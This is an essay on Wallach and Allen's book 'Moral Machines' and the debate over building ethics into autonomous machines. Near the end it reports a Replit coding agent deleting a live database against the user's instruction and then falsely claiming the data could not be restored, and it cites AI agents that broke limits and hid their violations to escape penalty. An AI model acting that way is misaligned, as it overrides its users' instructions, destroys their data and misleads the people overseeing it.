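# Wallach and Allen's Moral Machines: the case for building ethics into autonomous machines

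## The book and what it means by a moral machine

*Moral Machines: Teaching Robots Right from Wrong* is a book by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen that Oxford University Press published in early 2009. It is about machine ethics, or machine morality, which is the study of how to make machines take moral considerations into account in their own decisions. Computer ethics, the older field, is about what people should do with their computers. By 2009, software was already approving card payments, allocating hospital resources and regulating parts of the power grid. Wallach and Allen (2009) called such software "ethically blind", meaning that no explicit moral reasoning entered into its decisions. They argue that machines acting without direct human oversight in open settings need at least some capacity to weigh moral considerations, even if nobody ever builds a machine with the moral capacities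 of a person.

### Origins and aims

Allen is a philosopher of science and mind who had worked mostly on animal cognition. In the late 1990s the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* invited him to write an article on anything he liked. He had read a remark by an AI pioneer that the field needed philosophers to explain how to build machines that act ethically. He looked for earlier work on the question and found very little. In a 2022 podcast for the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute, he admitted that he can no longer find the quotation or say whose it was.

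Allen said in a 2010 interview, *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, "I am not an ethicist," so he brought in a colleague who was, Gary Varner. With Jason Zinser they wrote "Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent" (2000), a title borrowed from Kant that Allen now calls pretentious. They began with the technical question of whether a computer could compute what theories such as Kant's or Bentham's require. Wallach, who ran a working group on technology and ethics at Yale's bioethics center, then joined Allen and Iva Smit, a consultant with a doctorate in organizational and health psychology, for several further papers. One of these, *Why Machine Ethics?* (2006), already contains much of the book's argument in six pages.

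Wallach and Allen organize the book around three questions: whether the world needs artificial moral agents, whether people want computers making moral decisions, and how engineers and philosophers should design such agents. Seven of the twelve chapters are about design. The book's aim is more modest than its title suggests. Allen said a chief goal was to start a discussion about whether machines with only part of the human capacity for moral decisions would be better than machines with none.

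### The basic terms

Wallach and Allen coined "(ro)bot" to cover both physical robots and software agents, such as a wheeled hospital courier and a program that searches the web for personal data. Peter Danielson, who reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, thinks the word is misleading. Control systems on a power grid must act faster than any human could intervene, so the case for building ethics into them looks urgent. A data-mining program is under no such time pressure, and its owners could pay people to supervise it. He argues that using one word for both makes the case for building ethics into the data-mining program look urgent too. The complaint is fair, though it is more an objection to using the category carelessly than to the category itself.

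An artificial moral agent, or AMA, is a machine that takes moral considerations into account when it chooses what to do, whether or not it is conscious or responsible. Wallach and Allen write that moral agents monitor what they do and "regulate their behavior in light of the harms their actions may cause" and the duties they might neglect (p. 16). This account describes a kind of control and does not mention an inner life. Allen compares the word "artificial" to its use in "artificial sweetener", where the product resembles the natural thing in some respects and the label makes clear that someone manufactured it.

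Some philosophers would rather drop the phrase "artificial moral agent." Véliz (2021), in *Moral Zombies*, holds that the language of moral decision-making fits only real moral agents. She cites the roboticist Noel Sharkey's warning that such terms work as Trojan horses, bringing in related human concepts that the machine does not satisfy. Allen answers in an interview that the phrase sounds odd enough to put users on their guard. He offers no evidence for this, and in the same interview he warns that people will read empathy into a robot such as MIT's Kismet because its face looks sad when theirs does. The phrase's slight oddness seems a weak defense if a robot's expression is enough to mislead people.

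"Autonomy" caused more trouble than any other word in the book. Wallach and Allen use it to mean "independence from direct human oversight" (page 3). In the Kantian tradition, it means the capacity to govern oneself by reasons, and ethicists objected to crediting machines with that capacity, which Wallach and Allen never meant to do. In the Carnegie Council conversation, Allen explained the weaker sense by comparison with small children. Adults don't look away from a toddler for long, yet people leave machines to act in the world with nobody watching at all. The moral philosopher Jonathan Dancy, responding online to Allen's *The Future of Moral Machines* (2011), preferred to call such machines "independent", a term that might have avoided some of the dispute.

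Ethical sensitivity is the extent to which a machine can detect and respond to the morally relevant features of a situation. Allen includes noticing how people react. If a robot's action makes someone angry or sad, that is evidence about whether the action was acceptable, although the robot should not simply do whatever makes people smile.

### Two dimensions and three levels

Moral Machines classifies machines along two dimensions, autonomy and ethical sensitivity. Machines with operational morality are low on both. They work in fairly closed environments with few options, and their designers can foresee the situations they will meet and fix the acceptable behavior in advance. Full moral agents are high on both, and have the moral capacities and accountability of a normal adult human. Machines with functional morality fall in the wide range between. They have some built-in capacity to assess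 and respond to moral considerations, but less than a person has.

Allen says that he and Wallach did not intend hard and fast distinctions, and a machine can rank high on one axis and low on the other. An autopilot flies for hours without help but attends to little beyond the safety of the flight, so it has high autonomy and low sensitivity. Wallach and Allen still grant it a degree of functional morality. A program that advises doctors on informed consent has low autonomy, because it leaves the decision to the doctor, but more sensitivity than the autopilot, because it handles ethical considerations. Wallach and Allen were concerned that machines were gaining autonomy quickly while, as Allen put it in 2010, few researchers were working on sensitivity. Chella (2023), in *Artificial Consciousness*, reads the scheme the same way and concludes that systems with medium to high autonomy and low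 sensitivity are the dangerous ones.

Allen distinguishes operational from functional morality by who decides what is acceptable in the case at hand. The morality is operational if the designers decided beforehand, and functional if the machine has to assess the case itself, whether it got that ability from written rules, training or a mixture of the two. A common misreading confuses these levels with methods of construction. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for instance, equates operational morality with programming ethics in, and functional morality with letting the ethics develop.

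A driverless train can illustrate all three levels. On a closed airport loop with a fenced track and platform doors, engineers can list nearly everything that might go wrong, such as a passenger blocking a door, a suitcase falling on the rails or a sensor failing. They choose a response to each event, usually to stop, so they do all the moral thinking during design. Danielson notes that an elevator is a train of this kind, and that enclosing its shaft is enough to rule out trolley problems (philosophers' puzzles about steering a runaway trolley away from five people and toward one).

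Suppose the train runs on a city network with junctions and maintenance crews, and its brakes fail. Five workers are on the line ahead and a child is on the branch, a case that Allen and colleagues raise, and nobody has written a rule for it. They called the driverless trains of 2006 "ethically oblivious" because such a train would follow its instructions without taking into account that there were people on the track. To have functional morality, the train would have to register that there are humans on both lines, work out that either route may kill, count that against each route and choose on that basis. It might still choose badly, because functional morality is a capacity and does not guarantee good results.

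At the last level, full moral agency, an inquiry could hold the train itself to account. If it found the train's reasons poor, it would blame the train as it would a human driver. No machine has reached this level. Allen and colleagues compare a machine that unknowingly causes harm to a toaster that catches fire. The toaster is not to blame, though its designers might be. But Allen and colleagues add that a machine's blamelessness does little to protect the people it might hurt, so they want to build machines at the middle level without waiting for the top one.

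### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

In *Moral Machines*, a review of the book, Beavers notes that Wallach and Allen borrow from a different classification, proposed earlier by the philosopher James Moor. Moor (2006) distinguishes four kinds of agent, and his popular version, *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, gives examples. Ethical impact agents are machines whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Examples include robot camel jockeys in Qatar, which reduce the exploitation of child jockeys, and a watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design, like a cash machine that must pay out the right amount. Explicit ethical agents can identify and process ethical information across varied situations and work out reasonable resolutions when principles conflict. Full ethical agents can do this too,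 and also have consciousness, intentionality (mental states that are about something) and free will.

In Moor's terms, the closed-loop train is an implicit agent and a train that could weigh the workers against the child would be an explicit one, so the two schemes match fairly well in the middle. But Moor's first kind includes nearly any device and has no counterpart among Wallach and Allen's levels, which start where designers have provided for acceptable behavior. Moor also has no axis for autonomy. He counts an autopilot as an implicit agent however long it flies unattended, whereas longer unattended flight moves it up Wallach and Allen's graph. Moor defines the top category by metaphysical features, while Wallach and Allen describe it through the capacities and accountability of an adult human, which leaves them freer to say that the metaphysics is unsettled.

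The three philosophers agree on what to build. Moor thought that full ethical agents were too ambitious a goal for the time being, but that implicit ones were not enough.

### Can anything without consciousness be a moral agent?

Many philosophers think the scheme uses the word "moral" too loosely. Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, starts from the idea that an agent must be able to perform acts, as dogs can but trees cannot. Only people, though, deliberate on reasons. Himma holds that deliberation and understanding require consciousness, according to Semler's (2025) survey of the debate, *Moral Agency without Consciousness*. Others in that survey say that grasping why an act is wrong requires having felt moral emotions. Véliz argues that algorithms are "moral zombies" because without sentience they can neither respond to reasons nor govern themselves.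 A similar argument about free will is that if being moral means overcoming the temptation to do wrong, a machine that only executes its program cannot be moral, because it has no temptation to overcome.

Wallach and Allen reply that, for the practical business of designing AMAs, "functional equivalence of behavior is all that can possibly matter" (p. 68). A battlefield robot selects targets whether or not it is conscious, and how it selects them matters to the people nearby. In *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, Wallach grants that the skeptics may be right about true moral agency but maintains that engineers would still have to implement some aspects of moral decision-making to keep machines from doing harm. More speculatively, Wallach and Allen add that human consciousness and understanding evolved as solutions to particular challenges, and that other solutions may exist (p. 69). On temptation,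 Allen observes that artificial agents may not share the psychology in which selfish inclination conflicts with duty.

This reply works if the objection is about who deserves to be called a moral agent. It works less well if moral behavior depends on consciousness. If a creature that has never felt pain cannot reliably recognize what hurts others in unfamiliar cases, its lack of feeling would lead to bad behavior, and functional equivalence would be impossible for the reason the critics gave. In 2006 Allen and colleagues called it a central issue whether machine ethics needs faculties such as emotion or consciousness that may resist simulation. They expected that only trying to build AMAs would settle it.

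Semler goes further and argues that even real moral agency does not require consciousness, by which she means the felt quality of experience. She accepts that a moral agent must have information available for memory and reasoning, which philosophers call access consciousness. But she argues that four capacities moral agency needs (action, possession of moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding) can each exist without feeling. On action, for example, she points out that someone can pack a passport because they believe Switzerland is a country, even though holding that belief does not feel like anything. If the argument holds for all four, the objection fails even in the top corner of Wallach and Allen's graph. Semler is arguing about what could exist and does not claim that any present system has these capacities.

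Functional equivalence also needs a test. Allen, Varner and Zinser had suggested a moral version of the Turing test in 2000. A judge reads pairs of descriptions of morally significant actions, one by a human and one by a machine, with every identifying detail removed. If the judge picks out the machine more often than chance, the machine fails. They recognized that being indistinguishable from people may be too low a standard, because people often behave badly.

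### Moral development

Pritchard (2012), in *Moral Machines?*, asks how we should think about artificial moral agents that are only partly formed. Adults take great care over children's moral development because they hope the children will become full moral agents. Wallach and Allen talk of incremental progress toward full artificial moral agents, but Pritchard finds that they do not address his question, which has little to do with consciousness.

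Pritchard's criticism is a little harsh as a description of what the book covers. One chapter covers developmental approaches, and the 2006 paper describes a developmental route as perhaps the most practicable, though it questions the route's reliability because it so often fails with humans. But these passages treat development as a training technique, while Pritchard is asking what a half-formed agent will become. Wallach and Allen do have little to offer on that question, since they leave open whether a functionally moral machine is developing into anything. Danielson suggests dogs as a model, which would suit Wallach and Allen better than childhood. People trust dogs to follow some rules under some temptations, owners stay responsible for them, and no one expects them to become citizens. Allen, who has a background in animal cognition, has said that animals give some idea of what machines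 short of full moral agency might be like.

### The disagreement the authors left out

Wallach and Allen disagreed about whether a fully moral machine is possible, though readers of the book would hardly know it. The 2006 paper says that "our own opinions are divided" on whether a computer with the right program could have a mind. In the book they wrote only what both could accept, occasionally noting that they might not fully agree. Wallach told the Carnegie Council in 2022 that this choice was perhaps one of the book's greatest failings. He described Allen as a kind of functionalist, someone who thinks mental states are defined by what they do and therefore believes that people can in principle build fully moral machines. Wallach himself doubts that computational systems can implement some of the higher-order capabilities involved in refined moral judgment. Allen agreed with the description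 but said he was not a full techno-optimist. He suspects that these capabilities are less mysterious than Wallach supposes, but concedes that nobody yet understands them well enough to build them.

The case for functional morality holds whichever of them is right, as both men insist. But their disagreement affects how to read their graph. If Allen is right, the work engineers are already doing leads eventually to full moral agency, and someone will have to answer Pritchard's question about what these machines are becoming. If Wallach is right, that work will stop short of full moral agency, and better engineering will keep producing more capable machines with functional morality.

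## The argument that autonomous machines need ethical capacities

Wallach and Allen do not set out their case as a numbered argument. Pieced together from the book, the 2006 paper and their shorter articles, it has five premises:

1. Machines increasingly act without direct human oversight in open settings.
2. Designers cannot foresee every situation these machines will meet.
3. Some of the choices the machines make there will harm people.
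4. A machine that cannot represent a harm cannot weigh that harm when it chooses.
5. Confining the machines, supervising them or halting their development will not be enough.

A reader could conclude from this either that engineers should give such machines ethical capacities or that nobody should deploy such machines without them. The difference matters most if ethical capacities turn out to be impossible to build, because engineers could not follow the first conclusion and the second would rule out deploying such machines at all.

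### What Wallach and Allen conclude

Wallach and Allen firmly believe that engineers should try to build ethics into autonomous machines. In 2006 Allen and colleagues wrote that a system meant to minimize harm "must be cognizant of possible harmful consequences", and they called the design of such machines "necessary and inevitable". When Dancy suggested in 2011 that nobody should try to build machines that follow moral principles, Allen answered that he would need "a much more detailed case about the potential risks" before giving up on even a limited version of the project.

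They are more guarded about deployment. The 2006 paper treats restraint as a fallback if people cannot develop or manage artificial moral agents (AMAs) well enough. In that case, people should stop relying on autonomous systems and intervene more themselves. Wallach put the choice more sharply in 2009. He wrote that safety had made it a practical necessity to build moral faculties into machines, and that it was "either that, or we must stop autonomous (ro)bots being developed" for an ever wider range of activities, including weapons and service robots. *Moral Machines Guru takes moral high ground on autonomous weapons*, published by ICRAC, which campaigns for limits on robotic weapons, recounts that he later came to regard autonomous weapons as *mala in se*, evil in themselves. On this view, better software cannot make them acceptable, so on weapons he has gone beyond both earlier conclusions.

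In their 2006 paper, Allen and colleagues expected moral decision-making to allow machines to be used in contexts "that might otherwise be considered too risky". They meant this to reassure industry, but it also counts against the argument, because a machine with mediocre ethical capacities could end up doing more dangerous work than a machine with none.

### The 2003 blackout

The book's main real-world example is the power failure of August 14, 2003, which spread across the northeastern and midwestern United States and parts of Canada. Subways shut down, hospital patients suffered in the heat and police had to free people from elevators, according to Michigan Tech (2017). Wallach and Allen stress that control systems at the power plants started their shutdown procedures, "leaving almost no time for human intervention" (p. 18). The book also contains a fictional disaster set in 2012. In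 Yale Scientific's summary, security software classifies a series of blackouts as possible terrorism, locks down the airports and forces planes to land, and two of the planes collide.

The real blackout supports the premises about speed and foresight better than it supports the case for ethical machines. Michigan Tech traces it to a software bug and a missing alarm, and describes a local problem that should have been manageable. If so, people had a chance to act before the fast phase began, but missed it because a program failed to warn them. A working alarm would probably have done more good than a moral controller. Even a power plant controller that considered harm to hospital patients would have needed to know what the other plants were about to do.

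### Why nobody is watching

Machines act without oversight for different reasons. Grid controllers have to act too fast for people to step in. In his review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Danielson objects that data-mining programs do not, and that the companies behind them have "no excuse" for avoiding human oversight on grounds of urgency. He had studied the data-mining industry, which routinely treated a call to a toll-free number as consent to use the caller's personal information. He would not believe a company that said its software protected his privacy through built-in moral competence. He also thinks privacy is an easier problem for software than for physical robots, because programmers can log every access to a record and tag the record itself.

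One of Wallach and Allen's own examples shows a limit to the argument that machines need ethics because people do not oversee them. Allen once drove from Texas to California and did not try to use a particular credit card until he was near the Pacific coast, almost 2,000 miles from home. The card company's computer flagged his account as suspicious, and an employee removed the flag after he phoned and explained. Allen and colleagues tell this story to show that machines already make decisions that affect people's lives, and they ask how we would feel if an automated medical system refused a relative a life-saving operation. But in Allen's case, a person was able to correct the computer's decision. For decisions that can wait an hour, an appeal to a human is cheaper than an ethical computer and probably better. The lack of oversight is a reason to build in ethics only where people cannot keep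 up, or where constant supervision would defeat the purpose of having the machine.

### Moral situations and moral roles

Few people dispute that designers cannot fully foresee how their machines will behave. Allen and colleagues point out that hundreds of engineers in different companies may contribute to one machine, and possibly none of them understands how the whole will respond to new inputs. It is less clear that this is a reason to build artificial moral agents (AMAs). In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) attack the reasons for building AMAs in detail. They answer the point about foresight with the example of AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go. Its designers cannot predict its next move, but this harms nobody because it can only play Go. Eight researchers reply separately in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial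 Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), and one of them, the roboticist Alan Winfield, partly agrees. He says that every robot is somewhat unpredictable because the world is, so complexity is no special reason to build AMAs. Unpredictability matters only when a machine can also do harm.

Harm is a broad category. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins quote Matthias Scheutz, who holds that any everyday decision can become morally charged if some option might hurt someone. If that is enough to require moral reasoning, and if harm includes a leak of personal data that leads to blackmail or a refused mortgage, then televisions, fridges and kettles need moral reasoning too, a conclusion van Wynsberghe and Robbins call untenable.

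They distinguish being in a moral situation from having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home is in a moral situation, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Their main example is Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls for patterns in callers' breathing and speech associated with heart attacks and passes its findings to the human operator. Lives depend on these calls, but the operator makes the decisions and bears the responsibility.

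Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, agree that a toaster needs no ethics but argue that some machines do. Corti has a human in the loop, they say, but a self-driving car that has to brake in an emergency cannot wait for one. Fabio Fossa, in Poulsen and colleagues, goes further and argues that if a task takes moral judgment when a person does it, automating the whole task hands the moral part to the machine too. A fully automatic emergency service, for example, would decide who gets an ambulance. Alejandro Rosas, in the same collection, doubts that even this would require moral reasoning. Once Corti could recognize heart attacks as reliably as a person, it could send ambulances by following a few fixed rules, much as a cash machine pays out money.

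Fossa seems right that the moral role comes with the task, but Rosas also seems right that a machine can fill a small and predictable role without doing any ethics of its own. The Corti example does not refute Wallach and Allen's argument, which was always about machines without oversight, but the argument now applies to fewer machines. The claim of inevitability is weaker. Winfield, who builds experimental ethical robots, agrees with van Wynsberghe and Robbins that robots with explicit moral reasoning are not inevitable.

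### Whether safety is enough

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also deny that preventing harm requires building morality into machines. Lawn mowers have guards over their blades, elevator doors have sensors, and people do not normally use chainsaws in daycare centers. These measures prevent harm without requiring a machine to represent it. They argue that if the goal is to prevent harm, engineers should call the result a safe robot, not a moral one.

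This is a good objection to a careless version of the fourth premise, since a machine can avoid harms that it cannot represent. But it cannot weigh those harms against each other. Formosa and Ryan describe three situations in which that matters. A robot designed only to avoid causing harm will not pull a drowning person out of a river. A triage robot without enough medicine for everyone has to decide whom to treat first. A care robot that pursues only safety will keep pressing medicine on a patient who has chosen to refuse it. Fossa describes a bleaker case, in which a patient who is very weak but of sound mind decides to stop eating and the robot safely continues to feed her.

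Formosa and Ryan rely most on the self-driving car that must hit either one person or several, which is a poor example for their purpose. They admit that better brakes make the dilemma rarer, and they suggest that a car could handle it by counting the pedestrians in each lane and swerving toward the smaller group, a rule that an engineer can write in advance. The patient who refuses medicine is a better example. Designers could tell the robot to accept any competent refusal, but the patient may be confused today, or have mistaken one pill for another, or have refused a drug that she can safely skip once but not twice. At some point there are too many variations to write rules for, and the machine has to weigh the considerations itself. The premise about representing harm is therefore persuasive mainly because of the premise about foresight.

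*From Asimov's laws to real world challenges* describes moral sensitivity in limited contexts as an extension of the engineer's ordinary concern with safety, so safety and ethics may not be rivals. Adam Poulsen, for example, describes an autonomous wheelchair that lets an impatient user take over the steering and speed, to respect their independence, but locks the controls if the user is about to hit someone.

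### Confinement, supervision and the list of six

Danielson thinks Wallach and Allen neglect two simpler ways to keep machines from causing harm. One is to segregate them from people, as an elevator shaft does by keeping people off the track. The other is to keep them under human control, as when a surgeon directs a surgical robot's movements in real time. Wallach and Allen (2008) had posted on their blog in October 2008, before his review appeared, a list of six ways to build robots that will not harm humans. They rated how likely each of the first five was to succeed.

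| Strategy | Likelihood of success | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Keep robots in "stupid situations", where designers can predict every consequence | Extremely low | Engineers already build systems they cannot always predict, and customers want more of them |
| Keep dangerous weapons away from robots | Too late | Semi-autonomous weapons exist, though limits on their use may still be possible |
| Program in rules, such as Asimov's laws | Moderate | Rules conflict, but they work in very limited contexts |
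| Program in a single principle, such as the greatest good | Moderate | The calculations need enormous knowledge and computing power |
| Educate the robot like a child | Promising | This needs a few technological breakthroughs |
| Build in empathy, emotions and social perception | No estimate | These would improve rules, principles and education but are not enough alone |

So Wallach and Allen had considered segregation, at least on their blog. Danielson is right that their list omits human control. They do suggest that a machine might alert a human overseer when every option is harmful, but then ask whether such a machine is "sufficiently autonomous". Danielson replies that this could mean autonomous enough to do the job or autonomous enough to count as an AMA, and that these are separate questions. Only the first matters to someone worried about harm.

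Wallach and Allen rate confinement "extremely low" because they think consumers, industry and governments want machines that do more, and that businesses will sell them. This is a forecast about demand, and it leaves open how well confinement protects people when somebody insists on it. In the same post, they expect engineers to spend the next five to ten years on robots for fairly limited contexts, such as finance, medicine and the home.

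Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, similarly argue against Formosa and Ryan that self-driving cars and autonomous weapons create a need for AMAs only after people decide to release them, and that a law could forbid the release or require a human in the loop. Reiter, Norman and colleagues, in *Artificial Moral Agents*, a 2025 survey of the debate, report that critics describe the talk of inevitability as technological determinism, the belief that technology follows a course people cannot change.

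The drawbacks of confining machines are a better argument for giving them ethical capacities than the claim that they can't be confined. Robbins calls thorough confinement "envelopment". A dishwasher, for example, works inside a box, so it never has to avoid hitting people. Self-driving cars would need zones with special signs and no pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan object that human drivers would still endanger everybody outside the zones, and that even inside them a car might break down in front of another or an animal might get in. The strength of this objection depends on how much safer the cars are than human drivers, which Formosa and Ryan do not try to establish.

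Human control has drawbacks too. Danielson mentions the garbage trucks of Los Angeles, where a robotic arm let the driver work alone and so removed the colleague who might have watched the arm. He also cites the philosopher Robert Sparrow on military plans for small groups of soldiers to direct large numbers of armed robots. Sparrow argues that the soldiers could not oversee so many, so the robots would have to be AMAs. In effect, he accepts most of Wallach and Allen's premises, but he calls for a ban on deploying the robots because he doubts that AMAs will be ready in time.

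### Halting development

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also call for a halt, in their case a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills. Autonomous machines that aren't said to have such skills could stay on the market if they were safe. Wallach's 2009 alternative would do nearly the opposite, since it would stop the spread of autonomous machines that lack moral faculties.

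Winfield found the moratorium premature because in 2019 explicitly ethical robots existed only as a handful of laboratory prototypes. If they ever became practical, he would want public consultation first and stricter regulation than for other robots. Another objection is that a moratorium restricts liberty. Honest labeling would address the worry that buyers will think a robot cares about them, and it would leave informed buyers free to choose. If the worry is that the robots are dangerous, regulators should keep dangerous robots off the market whatever the seller calls them. Neither worry seems to justify a ban aimed at moral machines in particular.

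The fifth premise is the weakest of the five after these exchanges, because it depends so heavily on a guess about what people will choose to do. It is also hard to reconcile with the conclusion against deployment. If commercial and military pressure is too strong for a halt, it is presumably too strong for a rule that machines must wait until they have ethical capacities. The remaining argument supports building such capacities only into machines that are worth having in open settings, that people cannot supervise in time, and that will face conflicts too varied to settle in advance. Keeping these machines out of use until they have those capacities needs a further argument about how bad the harm would be and what people would lose by waiting.

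### Restricting general-purpose agents

In 2019 Erica Neely, another contributor to the paper by Poulsen and colleagues, predicted that people could not keep machines as restricted as AlphaGo, which only plays Go. A machine that is not limited to one purpose will face many kinds of situations, some of them moral, and it would be impractical for a person to intervene in each one. General-purpose AI agents, which take instructions in ordinary language and carry them out through other software, now test her prediction.

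In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent made by Replit. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and about as many companies. By Lemkin's account, the agent then told him that he could not restore the data, which turned out to be false. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones.

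The remedy was to confine the agent, and many experienced engineers would have recommended it before the accident. Accidental deletion is one of the oldest dangers in computing, even though nobody at Replit had planned for this particular case. An article on AIhub similarly traces an agent's decision to delete a production environment (the live system that customers use) to the permissions, training and deployment that people chose. Restrictions can therefore still work on a general-purpose agent if they limit what it can reach.

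The incident fits less well with the idea that a machine needs to represent harm, because Lemkin's instruction was in the conversation and the agent afterward described in fluent English what it had done wrong. Wallach and Allen never claimed that representing a harm is enough to avoid it, so the incident does not refute them, but a reader in 2009 could easily have thought that representing the harm was the hard part.

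Restricting access also has limits. Separate databases protect the live data while an agent writes and tests a program, but eventually the user will want the agent to change the live data, perhaps to merge duplicate records or remove customers who have closed their accounts. The permission this requires also lets the agent delete the wrong records. The user could approve every step, but that would use up much of the time the agent was supposed to save, and people who approve hundreds of steps tend to stop reading them. Ben Byford, in Poulsen and colleagues, quotes research on self-driving cars which found that expecting people to stay alert "may be overly optimistic". Backups can undo some mistakes, but not a payment or an email that has already gone out. When an agent has permission to take actions like these and nobody is really checking, its own assessment of the harm is the only safeguard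 left before it acts.

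## Building ethics in by rules, by learning and by both

Wallach and Allen describe two basic ways to give a machine the ability to assess harm. In a top-down approach, engineers design the machine to follow explicit moral rules or an ethical theory. In a bottom-up approach, they let it acquire moral behavior through examples, feedback or simulated evolution. A hybrid approach uses explicit principles to check and revise what the machine has learned. Allen, Smit and Wallach proposed this classification in *Artificial Morality* (2005), and Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues built on it when they surveyed 48 ethical machines in *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020).

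### Rules and theories

A top-down machine starts with principles and looks for an action that satisfies them. The most famous principles for robots are Isaac Asimov's three laws: do not harm humans or let them come to harm, obey humans, and protect yourself. Each law gives way to the ones before it. This ranking settles conflicts between the laws but not conflicts within one of them. Wallach asks what a robot should do when two people give it contradictory orders, and the first law doesn't determine which track a driverless train should take if it will kill somebody on either one.

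Engineers could instead treat the rules as soft constraints, which can yield to one another, but they would then need a formula for deciding which rule yields. Allen and colleagues call the likely result "bounded morality", since the machine behaves inoffensively only in the kinds of situation its designers predicted. In his 2010 interview, Allen points out that rules also have advantages, because they make the machine's ethical commitments explicit and people can use them to explain its decisions.

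Utilitarianism avoids conflicts between rules by having only one, which is to produce the greatest good for the greatest number. But it is difficult to calculate which action would do that. Suppose a robot has ten options at each step and has to plan ten steps ahead. It would have to evaluate 10^10, or ten billion, sequences of actions. A computer that evaluated a million per second would need almost three hours. If each action could also turn out in two different ways, there would be 20^10 possibilities, or about ten trillion, and the same computer would need about four months. The consequences of an action also continue beyond ten steps. Allen calls this a "computational black hole" because nobody can gather and process all the information that the rule requires.

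The problem is somewhat less severe than it looks from the arithmetic. Chess and Go programs handle far larger numbers by examining only promising moves. But the rules of chess determine who has won, whereas a utilitarian robot would have to estimate how good an unfinished situation is for everyone in it. Wallach notes that this would require extensive knowledge of the world and of human psychology.

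Kant's categorical imperative requires less calculation. In its best-known form, it tells people to act only on a maxim, or personal rule, that they could will to become a universal law. Powers, in *Machines and Moral Reasoning*, considers how a computer might process the imperative. The computer could, for example, state the maxim behind a proposed action, suppose that everyone acts on it, and reject the action if a contradiction follows. False promises fail this test because if everyone made them, nobody would believe a promise.

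Whether an action passes the test depends on how the program words its maxim. "Take other people's tools" fails, but "Borrow a saw without asking, to free someone trapped under a branch" passes, and almost any maxim would pass with enough added detail. Choosing the relevant details takes moral skill, which the test does not provide.

Allen and colleagues ask how an ethical theory can guide people if nobody can turn it into a program. A utilitarian could answer that the theory states what makes actions right, and that people and machines should both use rules of thumb in practice. This defense of utilitarianism seems reasonable, but the machine would then follow the rules of thumb rather than the theory.

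### A program for double effect

Wallach and Allen conclude that top-down theorizing is "computationally unworkable for real-time decisions" (p. 215). Danielson, in his review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, thinks they gave up too easily. His counterexample is a program that the computer scientists Pereira and Saptawijaya described in 2007. They began with studies of trolley cases. Most people would divert the trolley toward one person to save several others, but few would push a large man off a bridge to stop it. The doctrine of double effect fits this pattern because it permits some harms that are side effects of doing good but forbids harm as a means. The death on the side track is a side effect, while the man on the bridge has to be hit for the plan to work.

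The program works out the consequences of each action and then applies the doctrine to them, so it permits diverting the trolley and forbids the push. Danielson stresses that people can understand the program's reasons. Pereira and Saptawijaya later programmed the closely related doctrine of triple effect and used the two versions to explain why the doctrines lead to different judgments.

This refutes the claim that no serious moral principle can run on a computer. It is weaker evidence about real-time decisions in open settings, because the programmers had already described each dilemma in logical form. A robot on a real bridge would have to work out from its cameras how many people were on the track, whether they could get clear, and whether a falling body would stop the trolley.

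Researchers are still working on top-down methods. In *Don't fear, the machine ethicists are here*, Scallan (2026) reports on a November workshop in Manchester where Radu Calinescu presented SLEEC, a framework for turning people's expectations of autonomous systems into precise rules that engineers can check. Another speaker, Marcus Pivato, discussed treating moral theories as voters. In one version, each option gets points for its rank under each theory, so an option that ranks fairly high under several theories can beat one that ranks first under a single theory. This gives a machine a way to act when theories disagree, but someone still has to decide which theories to include.

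### Learning

A bottom-up machine starts with a learning method and a measure of success. In simulated evolution, engineers run many variants of a program in an artificial world, keep the ones that behave best and copy them with small changes. In reward learning, the machine tries different actions and receives a reward for the praiseworthy ones. Wallach also hoped for machines that would develop morally in stages, as psychologists such as Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg thought children do.

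Allen says the main strength of these methods is that a trained system can respond to new situations with limited information. The drawback is that when the system becomes complex, it is often unclear why it acted as it did. This also makes its behavior hard to guarantee, because good conduct in a thousand tests may depend on something that the next situation lacks. *Moral Machines* warns that capacities evolved in a virtual world may not work well in the physical one (p. 104). Danielson replies that many software agents never leave the virtual world.

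Another problem is that a machine learns whatever earns the reward. In *Can AI be Taught to Respect Ethical Boundaries?* (2026), the bioethicist Larry Churchill discusses AI agents that went beyond ethical and legal limits and then hid what they had done to avoid a penalty. He infers that any moral awareness they had was based on reward and punishment, the most elementary form of moral motivation. He may be reading too much into their behavior, but the problem remains even if the agents had no moral awareness. If trainers penalize only the violations they notice, an agent can avoid the penalty by behaving well or by hiding its violations.

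### Delphi

In the 2022 Carnegie Council conversation, Wallach described a program called Delphi as the first serious effort to build a machine that makes moral judgments, a description that discounts the 48 machines in the survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues. He also credited Delphi to OpenAI, but the Allen Institute for AI (no relation to Colin Allen) built it and put it online in 2021. Users typed in a description of a situation, and Delphi returned one of 20 or 30 verdicts, such as that the action was wrong or that it was okay. Delphi used a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. Its developers trained it on data that included people's moral judgments and was much narrower than the data used to train OpenAI's GPT-3.

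Delphi's developers hoped that cleaner data would produce better verdicts. Users quickly found that Delphi condemned mashing potatoes "violently" to feed one's children, but accepted genocide if it saved a certain number of people. It also produced racist and sexist output. Within a couple of weeks, the developers were adding disclaimers that Delphi was a research experiment and not a moral adviser. Allen easily got it to judge that a project like Delphi was unacceptable.

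The potato verdict shows why agreement with human judgments is, on its own, a poor measure of moral competence. Very few test questions involve violent mashing, so a model could agree with people on nearly all of them and still be reacting to the word "violently". A better test would change one detail at a time and check that the verdict changes when the detail should matter and stays the same when it should not.

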